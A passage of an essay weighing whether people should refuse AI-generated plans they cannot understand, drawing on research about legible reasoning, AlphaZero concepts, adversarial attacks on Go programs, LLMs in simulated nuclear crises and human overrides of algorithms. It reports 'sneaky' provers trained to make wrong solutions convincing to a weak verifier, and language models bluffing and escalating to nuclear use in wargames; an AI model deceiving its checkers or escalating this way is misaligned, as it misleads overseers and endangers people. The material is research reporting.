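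*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) compared how capable models were with how informative their written reasoning was to someone monitoring it, and found that the relationship varied by task. In a small DeepSeek model, capability and informativeness rose together on maths problems but often moved in opposite directions on other tasks. In a Qwen model, they moved in opposite directions on maths and rose together on programming.

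These results are evidence against a general rule that better reasoning must be harder to follow. But they only cover chains of thought on questions with known answers, and a legible chain of thought can still lead to a plan whose merit nobody can see. The results also don't show whether training a model to be legible makes it perform worse, which researchers at OpenAI tested directly.

### The price of training for legibility

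In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a GPT-4-family language model to solve grade-school maths problems, rewarding it only for correct answers. It became accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. The researchers gave solutions from different stages of training to human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge whether each was right. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that the contractors made nearly twice as many errors on the highly trained model's solutions as on those from less trained versions.

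To prevent this, the researchers had the model, called the prover, play a game against a much smaller model, called the verifier, whose early training used about a thousandth as much computing power. In each round, they trained the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Then they trained the prover by rewarding it for solutions that the verifier rated highly. These had to be correct when the prover was in its helpful role and incorrect when it was in its sneaky role. The next verifier trained on the sneaky solutions too, so the earlier tricks stopped working.

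In an example from OpenAI, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In an early round, the sneaky prover correctly worked out that Shawna was 9 but then claimed that five times nine is 36. Two rounds later, its arithmetic was all correct, but it wrongly made Shawna five times as old as Aliya and gave the father's age as 75. Someone who checked only the calculations would have missed the mistake. In a pilot study, contractors also found the later sneaky solutions harder to catch, though Kirchner and colleagues warn that the study had design flaws.

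By the end of training, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the original model's, and the solutions were correct much more often. But accuracy improved only about half as much as it did when training rewarded correct answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the original accuracies at roughly 60% for the legible model and 80% for the model trained only to be correct.

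The experiment also shows why the errors in the worked example could be worse than random, since wide search against a weak judge produced convincing answers that were mostly wrong. Kirchner and colleagues trained some provers only to convince the verifier, with no reward for being right or wrong. They counted this attack as successful if the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. Verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's computing power stayed vulnerable through several rounds of training. Those with a hundredth resisted the attack after the first round, at least for as long as the researchers continued it.

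A better verifier made wide search more useful. The researchers collected equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions and had the verifier choose the most convincing one. Verifiers from later rounds chose a correct solution more often.

Kim and Lee think that training a model to give checkable solutions lowers its accuracy largely because one model has to do two jobs. They trained one model, the solver, to get the right answer and another, the translator, to rewrite the solution so that a small verifier could check it, without changing the answer. On maths problems, the rewriting lowered accuracy only from 57.0% to 56.9%. An ordinary prover-verifier game, in which one model does both jobs, reached only 22.3% with similar models.

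These figures probably make the translator look better than it is. The ordinary prover had to write its checkable solution without working privately first, which Kim and Lee acknowledge could be another main cause of its poor score. They also did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. A headquarters could similarly have one system find plans and another restate them for the staff, so that it would not have to choose a weaker plan to get a legible one. As in the original game, however, the staff could check the plan without necessarily learning how the first system came up with it.

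Both experiments used school maths problems that the contractors could have solved themselves with more time. They show that training can make easy material harder or easier to check, but not whether it can do the same for ideas that no human has had yet. That would need to be tested in a field where AI systems are far better than people.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried this in chess by looking for concepts in AlphaZero's network that human players don't have. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, taught itself chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. An earlier study, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, had found that the network nevertheless contained many concepts that human players use.

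AlphaZero's network turns each chess position into long lists of numbers. The researchers compared lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines it had rejected. They looked for a vector v of weights that scored every position in the preferred line at least as high as the matching position in the rejected one (v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the lists for the two positions). Of all the vectors that met this condition, they chose the one with the smallest total weight, which tends to leave out irrelevant numbers. They treated each vector chosen this way as a candidate concept.

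Next they tested whether each candidate concept could be taught. They took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same move as the full version in positions showing the concept, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. A second filter removed 27.1% of those left, because they fitted human games as well as AlphaZero's own. Many of the discarded candidates may have been familiar ideas, or ideas that applied to only one position, so the figures don't mean that people could never learn 97.6% of what AlphaZero knows. But the grandmasters saw only concepts that the weaker version had been able to learn.

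Four grandmasters took part, all current or former world champions. Each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them. They then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A puzzle counted as solved if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 new ones afterwards. One went from none of 12 to five, while another went only from six of 16 to seven of 15. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

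In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn near his king, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. A few moves later, AlphaZero gave up its queen for a bishop and a knight, which are normally worth much less. White stands better because the pawn's advance exposed Black's king, and would be losing if the pawn had stayed where it was. Few players would find this plan, but it takes only a few sentences to explain.

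The study is small, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. They acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for odder moves, though they think players this experienced are less prone to that. They checked this with the machine student by also training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it learned less from those. They ran no such comparison with the grandmasters.

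It is also unclear whether the grandmasters understood the concepts in the sense the refusal rule requires. They could explain some moves, and one said a queen move stopped an enemy knight, protected a pawn and prepared a pawn advance that was "not natural". But the researchers had trouble saying what the puzzles for a single concept had in common. Players can learn to recognise good moves from examples without being able to state the idea behind them, as Go professionals do when they copy AI moves.

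An earlier version of *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) concluded that AlphaZero's extra knowledge was "ultimately not beyond human grasp". That may be true of the concepts that passed the filters. But even after the lessons, some of the world's best players missed more than half of the puzzles.

### How much of the gap can close

People will probably never understand some plans, however hard they try. Nobody has found a short explanation for most of the moves in the 262-move chess win, and there may be none. A translator can't restate a plan in a form people can check if no such form exists.

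The gap may also get harder to close as AI systems improve. When Kirchner and colleagues gave the verifier only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable and produced weak provers that were hard to follow. They suspect that a verifier can be too limited to check the work at all, though they could not rule out that their training settings had caused the problem. Teaching has a similar problem, because the system people learn from may already be out of date. Simpson notes that AlphaGo Zero, a version from 2017, won 100 games to none against the AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

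People can close much of the remaining gap in understanding, but each method has drawbacks. Officers can study an AI system's ideas in peacetime, as the grandmasters did, and then recognise more of its plans under pressure. This takes experts' time, and it won't help with an idea that first appears during the battle. Developers can also train a system to make plans that people can follow, but those plans may be weaker. MONA, a training method that discourages plans whose value an overseer cannot foresee, may also lead to weaker plans.

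Making plans legible may lead to better results even if it lowers their value. In the worked example, the best-looking of a thousand plans is worth about 1.025 when the noise is 3 and 2.29 when it is 1. If making the plans legible reduced the noise from 3 to 1, an army could lose half of the chosen plan's value and still do slightly better than with the opaque plan or the best of ten legible ones.

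People therefore lose most by refusing opaque plans when they have another good way to judge them, as chip designers do. Commanders in a new war have much less evidence for judging a plan, so they may lose little on average by refusing opaque ones, even if they would never understand the best plan available.

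## The cost of refusing against an opponent who trusts its systems

The third premise of the argument against refusal is that the opponent acts on its own AI systems' plans. If it does, a commander's fallback plan may be worth less than before. How much this should change her decision depends on what she stands to lose if the opaque plan fails.

### Break-even reliability

Suppose an opaque plan succeeds with probability p. Success is worth G, failure costs L, and the fallback plan is worth F on average. Acting on the opaque plan is then worth pG − (1 − p)L on average. This is more than F when

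p > (F + L)/(G + L)

The right-hand side is the break-even reliability, the probability of success above which the opaque plan is the better bet.

Suppose success is worth 100 and the fallback plan 30. If failure is worth −50, perhaps because the attack stalls and the troops withdraw, the break-even reliability is 80/150, or about 0.53. If failure is worth −1,000, perhaps because the whole army is lost, it is 1,030/1,100, or about 0.94. A system whose strange plans work three times in four is reliable enough for the first kind of operation but not for the second.

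Suppose the opponent trusts its systems, and this lowers the value of the fallback plan, F, from 30 to −20. The break-even reliability falls from 0.53 to 0.20 when failure costs 50, but only from 0.94 to 0.89 when failure costs 1,000. In general, the break-even reliability falls by the drop in F divided by G + L, so the opponent's behaviour matters less as the possible loss grows. Rivalry is therefore a much weaker reason to risk the whole army than to risk a raid.

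The small change can still matter. When failure means a loss of 1,000, the highest chance of failure the commander can accept rises from about 6% to 11%, so if her system works 91% of the time, whether she should use it depends on the opponent's behaviour. But she would have to know the system's reliability precisely. Measuring a success rate of about 91% to within two percentage points takes nearly 800 comparable trials, and no army has fought that many comparable campaigns.

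Investors are in a better position than generals to use AI they cannot understand. *The Machine Beneath*, a 2018 paper by three American military officers (Price, Walker and Wiley), describes how the hedge fund Man Group at first quarantined an AI trading system because its engineers could not explain its trades. The fund began using it widely after test runs made consistent profits, and by 2018 AI helped manage more than $12 billion there. Such systems occasionally make bad investments based on meaningless correlations. But unlike a general planning a campaign, a fund can limit the size of each bet, and it makes enough trades to find out how often the system is right.

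### When the opponent's trust is misplaced

A fallback value of −20 implies that the opponent's systems are good. Suppose instead that the fallback plan is worth −20 if the opponent's plan works and 60 if it fails, perhaps because the opponent has left its own supply lines exposed. If the opponent's plan works with probability q, the fallback plan is worth 60 − 80q on average. The opponent's trust in its systems hurts the side that refuses only if q is above 0.375. If q is lower, that side benefits from the opponent's trust.

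If both sides' systems are equally reliable, q equals p, and the commander should act when p is above (60 + L)/(180 + L). The table compares the results.

| The opponent | Break-even reliability if failure costs 50 | If failure costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses opaque plans | 0.53 | 0.94 |
| Trusts its systems and lowers F to −20 | 0.20 | 0.89 |
| Trusts systems as reliable as the commander's own | 0.48 | 0.90 |

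When the loss from failure is 50, most of the pressure to act disappears. An opponent whose systems work about half the time has about as many disasters as victories, and the commander can take advantage of the disasters by sticking to a plan she understands. When the loss is 1,000, the pressure is small to begin with but mostly remains, because systems have to be about 90% reliable before she should use them, and at that level the opponent rarely blunders.

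Hill and Blair support their warning about refusal with a remark by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, who expects militaries that "effectively integrate AI technology" to have an advantage. The remark applies only to effective integration, and an opponent who integrates AI badly may be easier to beat than one who ignores it.

These figures are invented, and the model behind them is crude. It allows only complete success or complete failure and assumes the commander cares only about the average result. It treats reliability as known, although the optimizer's curse will tend to make her estimate too high. It keeps G and L the same whatever the opponent does. In a real war, a capable opponent could make success less valuable, and two daring plans carried out at once could make failure much worse.

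The figure of 60 may also be too generous. An opponent that mistakenly trusts a plan to strike first with nuclear weapons harms everyone. In a review of a book on AI and geopolitics, Alnajar quotes the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider, who argues from experiments and wargames that anger or overconfidence is far more likely than fear to cause a pre-emptive attack. If she is right, an opponent that overrates its systems could be more dangerous than one that judges them correctly.

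Rivalry can lower how reliable a commander's system needs to be to justify using it, but it can also make the system less reliable. Price and colleagues imagine the United States and China rushing to field systems that give strategic advice. In their story, the United States starts using its newest system before testing is complete because leaders fear falling behind.

### When mutual trust is a prisoner's dilemma

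In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by making a particular choice whatever the other does, but if both make it, both end up worse off than if neither had. Arms races can have this structure. AI systems may seem to put rival armies in the same position, with each forced to trust its systems although both would prefer to keep relying on human judgment.

This dilemma can't arise in the model above. Because G and L don't depend on the opponent, a side that acts on its system's plans gets the same average result whether or not the opponent trusts its systems. If trusting alone is better than both sides refusing, then both sides trusting is also better than both refusing. The dilemma arises only if two sides that trust their systems damage each other in a way the model leaves out.

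Suppose failure costs 50 and both sides' systems work 70% of the time. Acting on an opaque plan is worth 55 on average against an opponent who refuses. Refusing is worth 4 against an opponent who trusts. Suppose also that when both sides act on opaque plans, the plans interfere and each side loses a further 40 points. These are the results for one side:

| | Opponent refuses | Opponent trusts |
|---|---|---|
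| Refuse opaque plans | 30 | 4 |
| Trust the system | 55 | 15 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by trusting its systems, whatever the other does, but when both trust, each gets 15 instead of the 30 it would get if both refused. An agreement to refuse would help both sides, but each would be tempted to break it.

The game depends on how much interference reduces each side's payoff. If the reduction is less than 25 points, both do better by trusting than by refusing, and an agreement to refuse would make them worse off. If it is more than 51 points, trusting is still the best reply to an opponent who refuses, but refusing is the best reply to one who trusts. This is the game of chicken, in which each side wants to convince the other that it won't back down.

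The dilemma disappears when the systems are unreliable. If they work only 40% of the time, acting is worth at most 10 and refusing at least 28, so neither side needs a treaty to make it refuse, as long as it knows how unreliable its system is.

The outlook can be more hopeful when failure would be catastrophic. If failure means a loss of 1,000 and the systems work 92% of the time, acting on an opaque plan is worth 12 even without interference. Refusing is worth 30 if the opponent also refuses, but about −14 if the opponent trusts its systems. Each side therefore wants to refuse as long as it expects the other to. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which reassurance matters more than punishing cheating. But in this model it arises only when reliability is between about 90% and 94%.

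An appeal to rivalry can't settle whether to act on these plans without estimates of how reliable the systems are and how much damage would result if both sides used them. Anyone who says both sides are trapped is assuming that the systems are good enough to be tempting and that the damage would be large.

### How an opponent can exploit trust

In these calculations, plans fail by chance. An opponent can also make them fail by finding a weakness in the system that produces them, as researchers have done with Go programs.

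Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs to defeat KataGo. Unlike KataGo, which learned by playing itself, each attacking program trained against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies when looking ahead. This training favoured any move that KataGo handled badly, even one that would be bad against any other opponent.

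The first attacker beat a version of KataGo that did not look ahead, by tricking it into ending the game while it was behind. The researchers blocked this trick and trained another attacker, which found a deeper weakness. It got KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring. KataGo failed to protect the ring in time and lost the whole ring.

This attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. When KataGo searched ten million positions for each move, the attacker still won 72%. Yet most amateurs can beat the attacker, because it plays Go badly. Training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

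A record like KataGo's is therefore a poor guide to how a system will do against someone who has studied it. Suppose a military system's plans work 97% of the time against ordinary opponents, but only 3% of the time against one who has found such a weakness. At the break-even reliability of 0.53, a commander can still trust the system if the chance that the enemy has found the weakness is below about 46%, but if the required reliability is 0.94, that chance has to be below 4%.

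The researchers could query KataGo's network as often as they liked, and an army would try to deny its opponent that access. But secrecy may not be enough, because similar systems can have similar weaknesses. Human experts learned the ring trick and used it, without help from a computer, to beat several other superhuman programs.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three ways of defending Go programs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). KataGo's developer had already tried one, adding positions from the attack to the program's training. The retrained network beat the original attacker but lost to new ones. *Beyond the Board* (2024), an account of the same research, reports that a new attacker won 65% of its games against the December 2023 network when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, and 27% when it searched 65,536. After the developer trained KataGo on that attack too,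 another attacker won 56% of its games at the higher setting.

For the second defence, the researchers trained a defender and an attacker in turn for nine rounds. The final defender beat every earlier attacker, but the last attacker won 42% of its games at the higher setting. The researchers then trained a separate attacker against the final defender, using less than 5% of the defender's computing power. This attacker won 81% of its games when the defender searched 512 positions per move but 4% when it searched 4,096, so the defence made attacks harder.

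The remaining defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with another type, the vision transformer. An attacker won 78% of its games against this program too. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the weakness probably doesn't come from the type of network, and suspect that it comes from training only on games the program plays against itself.

They also found that defending against any one known attack is easy, but the programs don't generalise from it to other attacks. Most of the later attacks look to a person like small variations on the ring trick, and a player who knows the trick can teach a beginner to avoid it.

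The Go experiments are a good argument for having a person watch the system. Someone who knew the trick could see that the ring was in danger and overrule KataGo in time. But she would only need to recognise one kind of blunder, which is much easier than understanding every move. The experiments therefore support stopping particular plans more than refusing all opaque ones.

A side that refuses opaque plans might beat one that acts on them if it studies the opponent's systems and finds weaknesses. Its own officers can understand and use what it finds, but it is much less clear whether it could find weaknesses in time against a secret system in a real war.

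### AI leaders in simulated nuclear crises

War also involves threats and bluffs. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, act as national leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the other side's move, announced an action, and then secretly chose which action to take. Both sides moved at once, picking from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more violent one and informed only the side whose choice it had changed.

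Both sides made nuclear threats or other nuclear signals in 95% of the games. Claude used battlefield nuclear weapons or escalated further in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and accidents twice escalated a lesser attack or threat by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing badly.

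Predictable restraint seems to have hurt GPT-5.2. In games with no deadline, it usually held back, its opponents came to expect this, and it lost all four games against the other models. When there was a deadline, it escalated much further and won six of eight.

In one of these games, GPT-5.2 often threatened more than it carried out. Shortly before the deadline, Gemini cited this pattern and predicted that GPT-5.2 would use only conventional forces. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear attack, which an accident turned into all-out war. A track record can mislead when incentives change. Gemini had many turns of evidence about GPT-5.2, but the approaching deadline had changed what GPT-5.2 stood to gain.

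GPT-5.2 chose mild actions; it was not following a rule to refuse opaque plans. A commander who follows such a rule can still choose violent plans that she understands. But an opponent who knows what someone will never do can plan around it, so a commander known to refuse strange plans might also be easier to predict.

A "win" in these games is also a poor measure of what a country would want. A model could win after both sides had used nuclear weapons, and the win rates don't show how many people would have died. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have caused part of the change in GPT-5.2. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) cautions that the findings don't extend to the real world, because the scenarios were extreme and governments often faced a first strike or annihilation.

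The simulations may be more informative about what happens when both sides trust such systems. After one side made a nuclear-level move, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time. If advisory systems behaved like this in a real crisis, and leaders followed them, each side's plan would make the other's situation much worse. This kind of interference can turn mutual trust into a prisoner's dilemma or a game of chicken.

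*AI as Strategist* (Mazarr, 2026) raises a similar worry. Mazarr had Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini respond to one another's moves in various strategic scenarios and then discuss the lessons. He found that even models aware of the risk of escalation could be drawn into a spiral of moves and countermoves. He expects AI strategists to trade dozens of moves a day, with leaders afraid to take back control because they can't keep up. He calls his evidence anecdotal because he used only a few models and scenarios.

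Neither experiment had human strategists play the same games. Payne cites an earlier comparison by Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Greater aggression doesn't imply greater skill, so the comparison doesn't show how much a country would lose by refusing such a system's advice.

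### Whether real opponents trust their systems

American writers on this subject usually have China in mind as the opponent. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a study of Chinese military writing, found that AlphaGo's victories had impressed Chinese strategists. Some expected machines to eventually make combat decisions too fast for people to keep up. This finding comes close to supporting the third premise.

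Other Chinese writers are more doubtful. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). He found Chinese defence experts worried that their military lacked the data, sensors, networks and testing needed to use AI well. American officers have similar worries about their own forces, and each side may be overestimating how much the other trusts its machines.

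Published articles are weak evidence of whether Chinese officers would trust AI in a war. An officer can write that AI will decide future wars and still reject a strange recommendation when his own troops are at risk. The Chinese Communist Party insists on close political control of the armed forces, which may make it reluctant to leave decisions to a machine. It could equally prefer a machine to officers whose loyalty it doubts. Nobody outside the Chinese military can easily tell which concern would matter more in a crisis.

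A related question is whether believing that an opponent relies on AI makes people act more rashly. *Algorithmic Stability*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, describes two crisis games that CSIS held in 2023. The 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security, played a country whose ally was in a dispute with a nuclear-armed rival. One group received an estimate of the rival's AI capabilities, while the other was told that these were unknown. The rival's moves were fixed in advance and became steadily more aggressive.

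In the first round, the two groups' responses did not differ significantly. Most players combined diplomatic, economic or other measures with military ones, and none relied on military measures alone. CSIS takes this as evidence that AI doesn't inherently escalate a crisis. But with so few players, the experiment could have detected only a large difference. The players also had no AI plan of their own to accept or refuse, so the games didn't test whether facing an opponent who trusts its systems would push them to trust their own.

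The premise also requires the opponent's plans to be effective. An article in Military Strategy Magazine points out that people who talk of incomprehensible but valid AI strategies assume that language models are suitable for planning campaigns.

### The cost of taking time to understand

Even if a commander would eventually understand every plan, the refusal rule would still delay her, and a plan that is attractive at noon may be useless by evening because the enemy has moved. Hill and Blair cite a 2024 simulation of a Taiwan crisis by the Carnegie Endowment, in which leaders made decisions more slowly because they questioned the logic of AI recommendations. Hill and Blair argue that people who must approve everything a fast system does will either rubber-stamp its output or slow it to human speed.

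Slowing down can still be worthwhile. In the earlier example, success is worth 100, failure loses 50, the fallback plan is worth 30 and the opaque plan works 70% of the time. Acting at once is worth 55 on average. If studying the plan would reveal for certain whether it will work, the commander would get 100 in 70% of cases and 30 in the rest, averaging 79. If each hour of delay loses 6 points, she should be willing to study the plan for up to four hours.

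If failure would lose her 1,000 points, she shouldn't act on the plan without studying it, so her alternative to studying it is to carry out the fallback plan at once for 30 points. In this case, studying the plan gains her 49 points and is worth up to about eight hours of delay. Real study is less informative than in this example, and delay may be much more harmful. But as with rivalry, the case for haste is weaker when a mistake would be catastrophic.

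Price and colleagues illustrate the danger of haste with a fictional war in the South China Sea. At 4:35 a.m., a Vietnamese fishing boat collides with a Chinese ship and sinks it. An American advisory system detects Chinese preparations and recommends a show of force, which American leaders approve at 5:15. A Chinese system assesses this as the start of an attack and recommends striking first, and Chinese leaders approve at 5:20. The American system then recommends a limited nuclear strike to end the attack. It correctly predicts that China will respond in kind but spare the American homeland, and by 6:24 millions of people are dead.

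The story is fictional, so it can't show how likely such a war is. Its leaders could understand a plan to strike first, but they didn't have time to find out whether the enemy was really about to attack. An hour's delay would have protected them better than a clearer explanation of the plan.

### Agreements to keep human judgment

If both sides are short of time, they might agree to give each other more. In *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy*, Gardels describes a proposal by the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. They accept that countries will have to automate some defences, but they want rivals to agree that people will make irrevocable decisions "at a pace conducive to human thought and deliberation".

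In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This political statement had no means of enforcement, covered only that decision, and didn't require anyone to understand the advice behind it. The leaders in the fictional war would have complied with the statement, because people approved every strike, including the nuclear one.

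By 2018, Price and colleagues report, 26 countries including China had supported a ban on fully autonomous weapons, while the United States opposed negotiating a binding agreement and Russia had said it would not accept one. The international talks on these weapons had a similar gap, because they were mostly about weapons that attack without human approval and largely left out systems that only advise a general or a president. Yet a leader who always follows such advice may have little more control than one who has handed over the decision.

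An agreement to act only on AI plans that humans understand would be very hard to verify. During the Cold War, as Gardels notes, the superpowers could count each other's warheads and launchers and use surveillance to check the totals. Inspectors have no comparable way to check whether a foreign general understood a recommendation. A government could have an officer sign every plan and then claim that the signatures showed human judgment.

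Rivals could more easily verify an agreement that gives leaders more time to decide. If they stored nuclear warheads away from their missiles, for example, leaders would have hours to think, regardless of what their advisers or machines recommended, and inspectors could visit the storage sites. In the CSIS games, players who didn't know their rival's AI capabilities also wanted more diplomatic contact and a shared understanding of what each side's systems could do. Such contact might be enough in an assurance game, where each side is willing to hold back if it expects the other to do the same.

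Conventional war is harder to slow down. A side that secretly broke an agreement to wait could win a battle before the other noticed, and neither could station inspectors in the other's headquarters. If AI systems became reliable enough to give a real advantage in conventional war, each side would find it difficult to trust the other's promise to act only on plans that people understand.

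## What happens when people overrule algorithms

Researchers have measured what happens when judges, managers and shop planners override an algorithm by rejecting its recommendation, but nobody has measured what an army loses by refusing AI plans. In most of the override studies, people did worse by overriding. But a minority did better, and some people followed advice they should have rejected.

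Someone can be less accurate than an algorithm overall and still improve on it. Suppose an algorithm makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations and 80 are right. A person overrides 20 of them. If she picks the 20 at random, about 16 will be right, so she spoils 16 good answers to fix four bad ones, and the total falls to 68. If 12 of the 20 she picks are wrong, the total rises to 84. When both kinds of mistake are equally bad, her overrides improve the results if more than half of the recommendations she rejects are wrong.

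Under the refusal rule, people override the recommendations they don't understand. By this arithmetic, the rule beats accepting everything only if those recommendations are wrong more often than right. If accepting a wrong recommendation and rejecting a right one do different amounts of harm, the threshold is the break-even reliability instead of one half.

### The outcome nobody sees

A court finds out whether a defendant misbehaves on bail only if a judge releases him, and an employer finds out how long a worker stays only if it hires her. Because of this selection problem, Simpson thinks hindsight can't show whether a commander made the right choice.

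Suppose an algorithm would release all 100 defendants in a group. A judge releases 90 of them, and nine misbehave. We can't tell from her records how many would have misbehaved under the algorithm, because we don't know what the ten she detained would have done. The 10% rate among those she released may not apply to them, since she may have detained them because she noticed something alarming. The algorithm's rate could be anywhere from 9%, if none of the ten would have misbehaved, to 19%, if all of them would have.

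Laboratory experiments avoid the problem by using questions whose answers the researchers already know. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. Adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better than the people, while adding AI tended to help when the people were better.

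Most of these experiments were about decisions. People and AI together seemed to do better in the few that involved creating something, such as a piece of writing. Planning is partly creative, so the average may understate how well a staff would do if it revised an AI's plan instead of just accepting or rejecting it. The experiments also date from 2020 to mid-2023, before most of today's AI systems existed.

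*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, describes laboratory work on predictions like those judges make. In one study, people who saw an algorithm's advice changed their predictions in only 7% of cases. In another, by Green and Chen (2019), the advice made people more accurate, but they still did significantly worse than the algorithm.

### Hiring managers and a job test

Outside the laboratory, researchers have to deal with the selection problem another way. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that hired people for a simple service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test of skills and personality, and a proprietary algorithm turned each applicant's answers into a green, yellow or red score. Managers could still hire whomever they liked. Half the workers left within about 99 days, often after weeks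 of paid training, so the researchers used length of stay as their main measure of a good hire.

Workers stayed about 25% longer once firms had the test. The researchers then examined 91,000 later hires by 445 managers. They counted an exception each time a manager hired someone while an applicant with a better score went unhired, then divided the total by the most exceptions the manager could have made. This exception rate averaged 22%. Managers with higher rates hired people who left sooner, with stays 6–7% shorter for each increase of one standard deviation in the rate.

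Because nobody knows how long the rejected applicants would have stayed, Hoffman and colleagues compared managers at the same location who had similar applicants. If managers made exceptions only when they knew something useful, those who made more exceptions should have hired better workers.

The researchers also looked at applicants whom a manager passed over one month and hired later. Among them, greens stayed in the job about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, though this estimate is imprecise. They stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them.

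The data did not include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had turned the job down would wrongly appear to have made an exception. The result held when the researchers looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, which makes it less likely that declined offers explain it. They also found no sign that managers were accepting shorter stays to get faster workers. But the study shows only that managers who often override the algorithm do worse, so a manager might still be right to make a few careful exceptions.

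### Bail judges

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, estimated the missing outcomes with a better method. They studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic American city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of misconduct and recommended release or detention. Misconduct meant missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ended. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

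A strict judge may see little misconduct simply because she releases few people. To separate skill from strictness, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she released 80% of defendants, they estimated how many would have misbehaved if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Their measure was

ΔM = M(judge) − M(algorithm)

where M is the share of released defendants who misbehave. A positive ΔM means that the judge did worse.

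The court assigned judges to cases roughly at random within each shift, so different judges saw similar defendants. When one judge detained someone, others had usually released people like him. Suppose that among defendants with low scores, judges who release 80% see 12% misbehave, and judges who release 90% see 14%. Extending this trend suggests that 16% would misbehave if the court released the whole group. The researchers made similar estimates for many score cut-offs. Without the random assignment, they could have said only that somewhere between 0% and 98% of the judges did worse than the algorithm.

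An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm, or roughly 750 more defendants with misconduct over the period. Nearly 70% of the judges would have had less misconduct if they had chosen their overrides by flipping a coin.

The less skilled judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an out-of-state address. They also overreacted to vivid events. After hearing a case in which police alleged that a different defendant had committed a serious violent offence while on release, they became much more likely to detain people with low risk scores.

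The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they seem to have made better use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, while the less skilled judges put more on demographic facts such as race. A court that wanted to let only the skilled judges override would have trouble identifying them, because the estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise. *Man and machine* also notes that 62 judges is a small sample.

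These judges could understand the algorithm they overruled. It added up points for facts such as earlier arrests, and they had been trained in how it worked. The study is therefore compatible with the refusal rule, but it still weakens the case for it. The rule sends people back to their own judgment whenever they can't understand a plan, and most of these judges' departures from the algorithm made things worse.

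### Overrides that helped

Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores the workers had seen with the corrected ones and found that the workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. This comparison avoids part of the selection problem, because the corrected scores show which of the originals were wrong even when nobody investigated the family.

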